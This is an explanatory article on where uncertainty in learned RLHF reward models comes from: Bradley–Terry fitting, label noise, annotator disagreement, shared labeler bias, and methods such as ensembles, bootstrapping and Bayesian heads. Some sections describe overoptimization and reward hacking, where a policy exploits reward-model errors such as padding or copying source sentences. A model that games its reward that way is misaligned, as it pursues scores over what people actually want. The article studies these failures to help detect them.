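# Where uncertainty in learned reward models comes from, and how much of it ensembles detect

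## What a reward model predicts and what it can be unsure about

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers of language models train it on comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses. They then use it in place of human judges, because training a language model requires far more judgements than people could practically provide. The language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

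A reward model's scores are estimates, and some are wrong. A common way to look for the wrong ones is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust the scores for any response on which they diverge. How well this works depends on where the errors come from. Chance in training produces errors that differ from model to model, so they show up as disagreement. A bias in the human labels pushes every model's scores the same way, so the models can all give similar wrong scores.

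### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) is the template for much of the later work. The researchers drew a post from the forum Reddit, had various language models summarize it, and asked a person to choose the better of two summaries (*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization*, 2022). These choices became the training data for the reward model. Gleave and Irving reused the data in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) and count 92,858 training comparisons on Reddit posts.

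The last step trains the policy, the language model that writes the summaries. The reward model scores each summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Human judges preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time.

Without some restraint, this step can end in gibberish that happens to score well, as Gleave and Irving note of earlier experiments. The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy (the same model before optimization). Training then maximizes

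average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the price of moving away. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the known solution: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, an extra point of reward makes a response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. The formula makes no distinction between a point of true reward, the score the intended judge would give on full reflection, and a point of error.

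Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues describe this as a mildly optimized policy and compute its KL divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.0 for n = 8,192, so each further step away from the reference policy takes many more samples than the last. Both methods favor responses with high scores, including those the reward model scores too high by mistake. With enough optimization by either method, the reward model's score may keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

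### Learned reward models and prompted judges in 2026

Some rewards in current training come from outside this pipeline. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sorts rewards into trained reward models, rules that check a final answer against a known one, and language models prompted to act as judges. Rules suit problems with a checkable answer, and developers differ in what they use for the rest.

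*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades responses against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains its grading and writing together, using a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still uses human comparisons to train a large generative reward model, which is a language model that generates its evaluation. This model supplied rewards throughout reinforcement learning and again in a separate final stage. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which score a finished response. It explains that outcome models provide steady signals but have superficial patterns that a policy can more easily exploit, while generative models resist this better but give noisier scores.

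*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) studies a reward model for image generation fitted to millions of pairwise human votes, alongside rubric-based rewards. Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Research on reward uncertainty, though, has dealt mostly with the scalar model fitted to comparisons.

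### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison yields a choice, and the reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

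Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 in 100 judgements favour the response with the higher reward. Gaps of 2 and 3 give 88% and 95%.

Training picks the network's weights so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)),

averaged over the dataset. If the reward model puts A one point above B and the judge picks A, the loss is 0.31; if the judge picks B, it is 1.31. Over many similar pairs of which 73% go the same way, a gap of 1 minimizes the average. The loss contains only differences, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. Two reward models can give the same response a 3 and an 8 and still agree on every comparison, and anyone who wants to read their disagreement off the raw scores has to centre the scores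 first.

Each label also records only which response the labeler chose. Hahami and colleagues point out that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 both enter the loss as the same hard label. The reward model can recover the strength of a preference only by pooling labels across pairs that it treats as similar.

### One score, no error bar

Consider a toy reward that depends on two features of a response, its quality q and its length ℓ in hundreds of words:

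r = a·q + b·ℓ.

Suppose people care only about quality, so the true weights are a = 1 and b = 0, but in the training comparisons every extra point of quality comes with an extra hundred words. Then r = q and r = ℓ make identical predictions on all the training data, and so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. Training returns one of these pairs. If a response is then padded with 300 words that don't change its quality, the padded version has a 50% chance of beating the original under r = q and a 95% chance under r = ℓ. Whichever model training returns, its score for the padded response doesn't show that the training data left the weights undetermined.

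The same is true of real reward models. Gleave and Irving observe that several settings of a network's parameters usually make similar predictions on the training data but may disagree on new inputs. They note that earlier work on language reward models used a single setting and did not account for this possible disagreement. Hahami and colleagues write that scalar models trained with the Bradley–Terry likelihood "provide no uncertainty".

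*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods, puts an interval around each score and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these intervals into a range of preference probabilities. If two responses score 1 and 0, each uncertain by one point either way, the gap could be anything from −1 to 3, so the chance that people prefer the first response lies between 27% and 95%. The point scores alone give 73%, and a standard pipeline passes on only those scores.

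A faulty reward can go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that several generations of its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and traces the habit partly to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without either word. OpenAI found the cause through user complaints, word counts and a comparison of training outputs. It does not specify whether a learned reward model or a prompted judge produced the signal, so this example of an undetected reward error is not evidence about Bradley–Terry models in particular.

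### Two meanings of 50%

The predicted preference alone doesn't show how uncertain a reward model is, because a prediction of 50% can come either from not knowing which reward function is right or from people being evenly split. In the toy example, let A be one point better than B, and B a hundred words longer than A. People prefer A with probability 73% under r = q and 27% under r = ℓ, so someone who considers both models equally plausible will predict 50%. Now let C and D match in quality and length. Both models predict 50%, and people really would split evenly. More comparisons of the right sort would move the prediction for A and B to 73% but leave the prediction for C and D at 50%.

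The standard names for the two cases are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, in Gleave and Irving's definition, comes from irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *RewardUQ* gives the usual way to separate them, which splits the variance of the label:

total variance = variance across models of the predicted preference + average over models of the label's own variance.

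The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. For A against B, the label is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. The two predictions, 0.73 and 0.27, have a variance of 0.053, which is the epistemic term. Each model by itself implies a label variance of 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.197, which is the aleatoric term. Only about a fifth of the variance is epistemic, even though the two models predict opposite choices. For C against D, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is the full 0.25. A single reward model gives the total variance but no way to divide it into the two terms.

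Gleave and Irving used an algorithm to choose which 4,096 summary comparisons to reveal labels for. For each choice, the algorithm considered 16 random pairs and took the one whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. They conjecture that the algorithm kept picking pairs on which people's own preferences are close to 50/50, so the labels added little information. This would explain the result, but the experiment does not establish it, because choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement should avoid the problem and did no better.

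### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted preferences match the observed frequencies. For example, when it assigns a response a 73% chance of being preferred, people should choose that response 73% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. *RewardUQ* reports an error below 0.1 for the methods it examined on base models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions cluster around 50%, and those further from 50% are slightly overconfident.

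A reward model can be well calibrated and still have learned little about which responses people prefer. A model that assigned 50% to every pair would be perfectly calibrated, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, but it would be useless. Calibration also depends on the pairs used to measure it, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary summaries may be poorly calibrated on those an optimized policy writes. Gleave and Irving's reward models predicted preferences with good calibration, but the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

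### Where the boundary lies

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the evidence one could collect. Suppose half the judges like short answers and half like long ones. If the labels are anonymous, the preference rate for a pair that differs only in length will stay near 50% however many labels the developer collects, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the developer records who gave each label, most of the choices become predictable after a few comparisons per judge, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Similarly, a developer who can pay for a second look can remove a hurried judge's mistakes, which would be irreducible noise if only hurried labels were available.

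The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the assumed statistical model. *RewardUQ* explains that under Bradley–Terry, the reward is a fixed function and only the label is random, so uncertainty about the reward itself is entirely epistemic. Some researchers instead let each reward vary randomly around a mean, which makes part of the uncertainty about the reward aleatoric by assumption. This also flattens the logistic curve. With a mean gap of 1 and a noise variance of 2 on each reward, the predicted probability that the response with the higher mean is preferred drops from 73% to about 65%.

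### Measuring error against a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the gold reward model set-up, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and labels the comparisons used to train "proxy" reward models. The gold model can also score everything the policy later writes, so researchers can compare the proxy's score with a known stand-in for the true reward.

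The gold model is generally much larger than the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In the basic version, the response with the higher gold score always wins the comparison, so the labels have no noise unless the researchers add it.

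### Candidate sources of error

The labels may be noisy, or biased in one direction, as when judges in a hurry favour the longer answer. There may be too few comparisons to determine the weights on quality and length. Two training runs on the same comparisons may produce different weights because their random seeds differ. The model may be unable to express the true reward, which is called misspecification. For example, if people like length up to 300 words and dislike it beyond that, no single weight on length can represent that preference, however much data there is. The optimized policy may also write responses unlike those in the training comparisons, which is called distribution shift.

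Distribution shift differs from the other sources in this list because it seems to enlarge their errors without creating any of its own. A reward model with exactly the right function would score padded responses correctly too. In the toy example, the comparisons did not distinguish r = q from r = ℓ even before any policy wrote a padded response, but this ambiguity mattered only once padding appeared. Optimization causes the shift by moving the policy toward high scores, including mistaken ones, so the size of the error depends on the optimizer as well as the data. Because the underlying gap is in the evidence, the remedy is to collect new comparisons on padded responses. These would separate the weight on quality from the weight on length, provided the judges do not themselves reward padding.

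## Noise, disagreement and bias in the preference labels

Suppose 73 of 100 labels favor response A over response B. Every labeler may lean toward A but sometimes pick B by mistake or on a whim. Or 73 labelers may always pick A and 27 always pick B. Or the labelers may be in a hurry and pick A because it is longer, though most of them would choose B after a careful reading. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the counts, so the fitted reward gap is about 1 in every case.

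### Effects on the fitted reward

Random labeling mistakes shrink the learned reward gaps. If the true gap between two responses is 1, the better one wins 73% of considered choices. If labelers record the wrong choice 10% of the time, it wins 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 68% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 0.78. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.8. With 25% wrong choices, the rate that Coste and colleagues simulate, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.47. The better response still gets the higher score as long as labelers record the wrong choice less than half the time.

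But mistakes may be more common on some comparisons than on others. Gleave and Irving report that the noise in their summary comparisons varies widely from pair to pair. If labelers make more mistakes on technical questions, the reward gaps between answers shrink most there, and the policy gains the least reward from improving its technical answers.

Stable disagreement among labelers can produce a reward model that matches nobody's preferences. In the toy reward r = a·q + b·ℓ, suppose half the labelers have weights a = 1, b = 1 and the other half a = 1, b = −1. Their labels cancel out on pairs that differ only in length, so the fitted b is 0 even though every labeler cares about length. Training on this reward does not push the policy toward the length either group wants. If instead 80% of labelers have b = −1, a response that is a hundred words longer but no better wins 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8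 × 0.27 ≈ 36% of the labels. The fitted b is then about −0.57, and the policy learns to write short answers for everyone.

Now suppose all labelers care only about quality, but when hurried they add half a point for every extra hundred words. Training then gives b = 0.5, just as it would if they really preferred longer responses. Padding a response with 300 words raises its score by 1.5 points, enough to rank it above a response that is one point better.

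### What agreement rates measure

The simplest way to estimate label noise is to give several people the same pair and count how often they agree. If each picks A with probability 73%, two labels agree 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 60.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa rescales this so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Here it is (0.606 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.21. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) sent 5% of their queries to five different labelers to measure agreement. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%.

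An agreement rate doesn't show whether labelers are inconsistent or have different tastes. Two people agree 61% of the time if each picks A with probability 73%, and also if 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Asking the same person again would distinguish the two cases, provided the person has forgotten the first answer. An inconsistent labeler would repeat the earlier choice 61% of the time, and a labeler with a fixed taste would always repeat it.

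Another way is to read the disputed pairs and look for a reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2 diverged. Differences in verbosity contributed to 38% of the disputes they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and factual or other errors to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects taste or unclear prompts. But the researchers judged the causes themselves and agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.6).

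Standard practice removes these disputes from the reward model's training data. Developers often keep only the majority vote, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the aggregated ratings in HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 where they disagreed. So the scores for disputed pairs resembled those for clear wins more than one might hope.

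### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or the instructions the labeler followed. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of all pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them. A response's Borda count is the probability that it is labeled better than an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. Borda count is also a voting rule, and voters can gain under it by misreporting their preferences. Labelers who want to influence the reward model have the same incentive.

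Votes also don't show how much a choice matters to the voter. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, while high-income students find the information a slight nuisance. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point from hearing it and 20% gain 10. The average effect is +1.2 points, but 80% of the labels favor responses without the information, so the reward model gives responses that include it a lower score.

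Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it is given. The learned ranking is correct if hidden context adds independent noise to each response's utility, with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Random labeling mistakes therefore do less damage than disagreement about particular kinds of response.

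### Learning a variance from comparisons

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of utilities in place of a single score. In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. If the utilities of A and B are independent and normally distributed, their difference is also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². A wins when the difference is positive, so the loss for a label that prefers A is

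−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean gap of 1, A wins 76% of the time if both standard deviations are 1, and 59% if both are 3.

A single pair cannot determine the spread of scores, because doubling both standard deviations and the gap between the means leaves the loss unchanged. Estimating the spread requires many comparisons. A divisive response will lose to some poor responses and beat some excellent ones, while a mediocre response that everyone rates alike will do neither.

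The main test used a public dataset in which labelers judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers measured r², the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². This estimates how much of the variation in utility the response text explains. r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower value for the combined labels reflected the conflict between the two instructions, even though the model had no information about which one applied.

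The spread was also useful for scoring. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A second version of the method assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced utility values instead of assuming a normal distribution. This version preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when responses were ranked by the mean of the distribution. Ranking by the first percentile, which penalizes responses that score badly under either instruction, lowered that to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, two points below the standard model's.

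Disagreement between individual people is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the loss above and used its output to identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured the chance that a disputed pair ranks above an undisputed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The model reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but predicted preferences less accurately than Bradley–Terry. Their own mean-and-variance model, which also learned from ties and from the stated strength of each preference, reached 0.62 and 0.58 without losing accuracy. Using small reward gaps in Bradley–Terry models to identify disputed pairs did slightly worse than guessing, so the learned variance adds a little information.

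### Learning a spread from ratings

Ratings show spread more directly than comparisons do. If half the annotators give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the conflict is visible in the data. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, fits several quantiles of the ratings for attributes such as helpfulness. For quantile τ, a prediction v and a rating y, the loss is

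τ(y − v) if y ≥ v, and (1 − τ)(v − y) if y < v.

At τ = 0.9, the quantile loss penalizes a prediction that is one point too low nine times as much as one that is one point too high, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. Several quantiles can trace a distribution with two peaks, which a mean and a variance cannot. A second network, trained on comparisons, sets the weight of each attribute for a given prompt.

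RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Dorka reports a score of 91.2, against 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Most of this gain probably comes from the attribute ratings, because ArmoRM, a model of the same size that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. RewardBench also doesn't test whether the predicted spread is right.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s to each attribute's rating R. Apart from a constant, the loss is log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²). For responses that the network can't tell apart, this is lowest when μ and s equal the mean and standard deviation of their ratings. The researchers also tried drawing a score from the predicted distribution and penalizing its squared distance from the rating. That loss always falls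 as s shrinks, so s dropped to around 0.01 and no longer measured the spread of the ratings. Yet this version scored higher on RewardBench (92.9) than the version with a meaningful variance (91.7) or one with no variance (92.0).

They trained on HelpSteer2. According to Zhang and colleagues, its earlier releases contained only ratings aggregated across annotators. The learned variance therefore probably reflects how hard an aggregated rating is to predict from the text, and only indirectly how much annotators disagree.

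### Penalizing overlap

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, return to comparisons and keep the logistic function. Their model predicts the chance that A wins by averaging σ(z) over a normal distribution for the reward gap z, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². The loss is the negative logarithm of this average. A larger variance pulls the prediction toward 50%, which lowers the loss when the label contradicts the order of the means and raises it when the label agrees. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry itself is a special case of treating scores as random.)

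Sun and colleagues don't use s as the measure of uncertainty. They compute how far a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The uncertainty u is a response's average overlap with many other responses, and the policy maximizes μ − 10u. In an experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged a 3-billion-parameter policy's responses against GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 training steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps for a policy trained with a Bradley–Terry model. The best of three ways to combine five Bradley–Terry models reached 50.3%. Penalizing s directly worked less well than penalizing overlap.

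This penalty may work for reasons other than caution. If every s is 1, two responses with equal means overlap completely, while two whose means differ by 4 points have an overlap of only 0.14. An unusually high score therefore gets a small penalty, even if it is a mistake. Ordinary scores get the largest penalties, so the policy gains more from producing responses with unusually high scores.

### Learned variance on unfamiliar responses

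In a paper subtitled "Teaching Reward Models to Know What is Unknown", Lou and colleagues report that their model predicted much wider distributions for multiplication problems, which stood in for unfamiliar inputs, than for examples from its training data. Discarding high-variance predictions improved accuracy on held-out prompts. Penalizing high-variance responses during policy training raised the policy's win rate against the starting policy above the 60.2% it reached without the penalty. Sun and colleagues similarly found higher uncertainty on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models showed roughly the same disagreement on all of them.

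Training fits the variance to the spread of labels, but there are no labels to fit far from the training data. Suppose that in the toy example annotators disagree less about longer answers, so that s is 1 at 100 words, 0.5 at 200 and 0.25 at 300. A model that continues this pattern will predict s ≈ 0.002 at 1,000 words, a length absent from its training data. If disagreement had grown with length, the same kind of model would have predicted a very large spread. Neither prediction reflects how much the model has learned about 1,000-word answers.

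Research outside language models supports this objection. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) argues that aleatoric uncertainty exists only where the data-generating process is defined, and gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier given pictures of clothing. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that learned aleatoric uncertainty did not increase on inputs unlike the training set, but epistemic uncertainty did.

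The tests on reward models are weaker than they look. Lou and colleagues drew their familiar examples from the training set and chose ones with consistent scores, which favors a low predicted variance. The multiplication answers they list are all correct, and careful raters would hardly disagree about a correct product, so the wide distributions for these answers are poor estimates of human disagreement. They might still be a useful warning, but the loss doesn't ensure that variance will rise on other unfamiliar topics. Another possible explanation for Sun and colleagues' results is that they measure a dataset's uncertainty by the overlap between its responses, so a model that gives all mathematics answers similar scores will appear uncertain about mathematics even if s is unchanged.

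Lou and colleagues accept that the variance of one model captures aleatoric uncertainty, so they train an ensemble of three such models, which differ in random seed, initial output-layer weights and batches of training data. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between the models' scores for the same response, and this gap was larger on the multiplication problems. *RewardUQ* also treats mean-and-variance models as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty and ensembles as estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

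The reply is sound in principle, because two models can disagree about a response that nobody has labeled, but they may not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulates. More data narrows the range of plausible models without making those inputs any more familiar.

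### When most labelers share a bias

Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 labels per task to train policies to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The policies trained on the most labels copied whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred their output to human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copying the first three sentences of the text did even better, at 97% and 89%.

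The preference was partly sensible. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a policy trained to imitate human summaries. But they did not think accuracy explained why labelers ranked copies above human-written summaries. They attributed the ranking to copying being very easy to check, so that labelers who looked mainly for it could work quickly. Gleave and Irving say that labelers under time pressure used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

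More labels from the same people, working in the same way, could not have exposed the bias. In the toy example, labelers who truly value length at 0.5 per hundred words produce the same labels as hurried labelers who don't value length but credit it at the same rate. Either way, the longer of two equally good responses wins 62% of the time. The standard error of that rate is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels on such pairs, and about 0.5 with 10,000. More labels bring the estimate closer to 62%, but careful judges would split evenly. A new evaluation by the same labelers would confirm the wrong answer, a danger that Ziegler and colleagues point out themselves.

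Measures of spread don't detect a bias that labelers share either, because it makes them agree more. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of their training labels and found that their model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal a shared bias either, because the members all learn it.

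Shared biases may also affect current reward models. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a popular reward model score answers to a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who was not a winner that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. The researchers attribute such gaps partly to biases and other artifacts in the ratings, though this example alone can't show whether the labels or another part of training caused them. They argue that averaging won't remove these errors, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

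Detecting a bias that labelers share takes a different kind of evidence. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with the hired labelers only 46% of the time on Reddit summaries, less often than with one another. They found the copying by counting how many summary sentences also appeared in the source. For later projects, they suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, and collecting labels in batches to leave time to check their quality before training continues.

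## Uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons

Even if every labeler judges carefully and wants the same thing, a finite set of comparisons leaves some uncertainty about the reward function. If the reward is linear in known features, a short formula gives this uncertainty for any pair of responses. Under the same model, it can be small for one pair and very large for another.

### The standard error of a reward gap

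The toy reward is r = θᵀφ, where φ = (q, ℓ) contains a response's features and θ = (a, b) contains their weights. For training pair i, zᵢ is the first response's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability pᵢ = σ(θᵀzᵢ).

Training looks for the weights at which the slope of the total loss is zero. Pair i adds (pᵢ − yᵢ)zᵢ to the slope, where yᵢ is 1 if the judge picks the first response and 0 otherwise. At the true weights this term is zero on average, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ, a matrix containing the products of the entries of zᵢ. Summing over the dataset gives the information matrix:

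H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

H is also the curvature of the loss, so a chance slope of g moves the minimum by about H⁻¹g. The variance of g is H, which gives the fitted weights a covariance of about H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹. For two new responses whose features differ by z, the standard error of the reward gap is therefore

√(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are evenly matched. At a gap of 3 points it is only 0.045, because the result is nearly certain. One evenly matched comparison therefore gives as much information as between five and six comparisons at that gap with the same feature difference.

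The labels enter H only through the fitted probabilities. Reversing every label would flip the sign of both weights and leave every standard error unchanged. The formula measures how precisely the data determine the weights, assuming the labels are unbiased.

### Quality, length and coverage

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons between closely matched responses, each with a factor of about 0.25. The differences in quality and length are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.01 for length, so the two responses in a pair typically differ by about 10 words. H is then about 1,000 × 0.25 × diag(1, 0.01) = diag(250, 2.5), a matrix with these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard error is 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 for the weight on quality and 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63 for the weight on length.

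A typical training difference is z = (1, 0.1), which has a standard error of √(1/250 + 0.01/2.5) ≈ 0.09. If the better response is also 300 words longer, z = (1, 3) and the standard error is √(1/250 + 9/2.5) ≈ 1.90. If the fitted gap is 1 in both cases, the 95% interval for the chance that people prefer the better response is 70% to 76% for the typical pair and 6% to 99% for the pair that differs by 300 words.

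| Data | Standard error for (1, 0.1) | Standard error for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| 4,000 comparisons of the same kind | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 comparisons, plus 100 between equally good responses 300 words apart | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Collecting four times as much data halves both standard errors. Reducing the second to 0.09 this way would take about 450,000 comparisons. Adding a hundred comparisons that vary length is far more effective, because the original data barely cover differences in length.

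The example slightly overstates how informative the comparisons are. If the true weight on quality is 1, many of the pairs are further from a tie than assumed, so the standard errors are 10 to 20% larger.

In the earlier version of the example, every extra point of quality came with an extra hundred words, so all the training differences point in the direction (1, 1), and H contains no information about the direction (1, −1). H therefore has no inverse, and the standard error of the reward gap between two responses that differ only in length is infinite at any sample size.

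For a real reward model, φ is usually the output of the network's last hidden layer, which has thousands of entries. The poorly covered directions in it are harder to name than "length", but a developer can compute the same formula.

### Resampling the comparisons

The bootstrap estimates the standard error without computing H. The developer draws 1,000 comparisons at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000, which leaves out about 37% of them and repeats others. The developer trains a reward model on this sample, then draws new samples and trains a model on each. The standard deviation of a reward gap across the trained models estimates its standard error. According to *RewardUQ*, Gleave and Irving used resampled datasets for their ensembles, as did Lou and colleagues.

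In a linear model, resampling the comparisons reveals uncertainty that changing the random seed can't. When H has an inverse, the loss has only one minimum, so five linear models trained to convergence on the same 1,000 comparisons agree exactly, whatever their seeds. They give the long response the same reward, although the standard error of that reward is 1.90.

Resampling takes a lot of compute because each resample requires training a separate model and scoring every response with it. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K models as √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five models. Reducing this to 10% would take about 200 models.

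The bootstrap also fails when the data don't cover a direction at all. If training starts at a = b = 0 in the earlier case, where quality and length always rise together, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Both weights therefore end near 0.5 on every resample, and every model adds about 1.5 points for 300 words of padding. The models hardly differ, even though the comparisons contain no evidence on whether padding deserves any reward.

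### Bayesian heads and Laplace approximations

A Bayesian linear head handles that case better. It fits one layer of weights on top of a pretrained network's features, with a normal prior on each weight that has mean zero and variance 1/λ. The fitted weights minimize the usual loss plus a penalty on their squared size. The prior adds λ to each diagonal entry of H, so H always has an inverse.

With λ = 1, the standard error falls from 1.90 to 1.60 for the long response in the table, but only from 0.09 to 0.08 for the typical pair. The prior matters mainly where data are sparse. When quality and length always rise together, the head's standard error for a gap of 300 words is about 2.1. Nearly all of this comes from the prior, so its size depends on the developer's choice of λ. The bootstrap, by contrast, shows almost no uncertainty in this case.

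The head takes little compute. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, and the developer inverts it once. Hahami and colleagues count one forward pass per response, plus a matrix-vector product whose compute grows with the square of the number of features.

Some implementations simplify H further by leaving out the factors p(1 − p). These factors change whenever the weights do, so a developer who keeps adding comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum. Without them, *RewardUQ* can update H one comparison at a time. In the example, omitting the factors would halve every standard error, which a single scale factor could correct. In real data, omitting them also gives lopsided comparisons as much influence as close ones.

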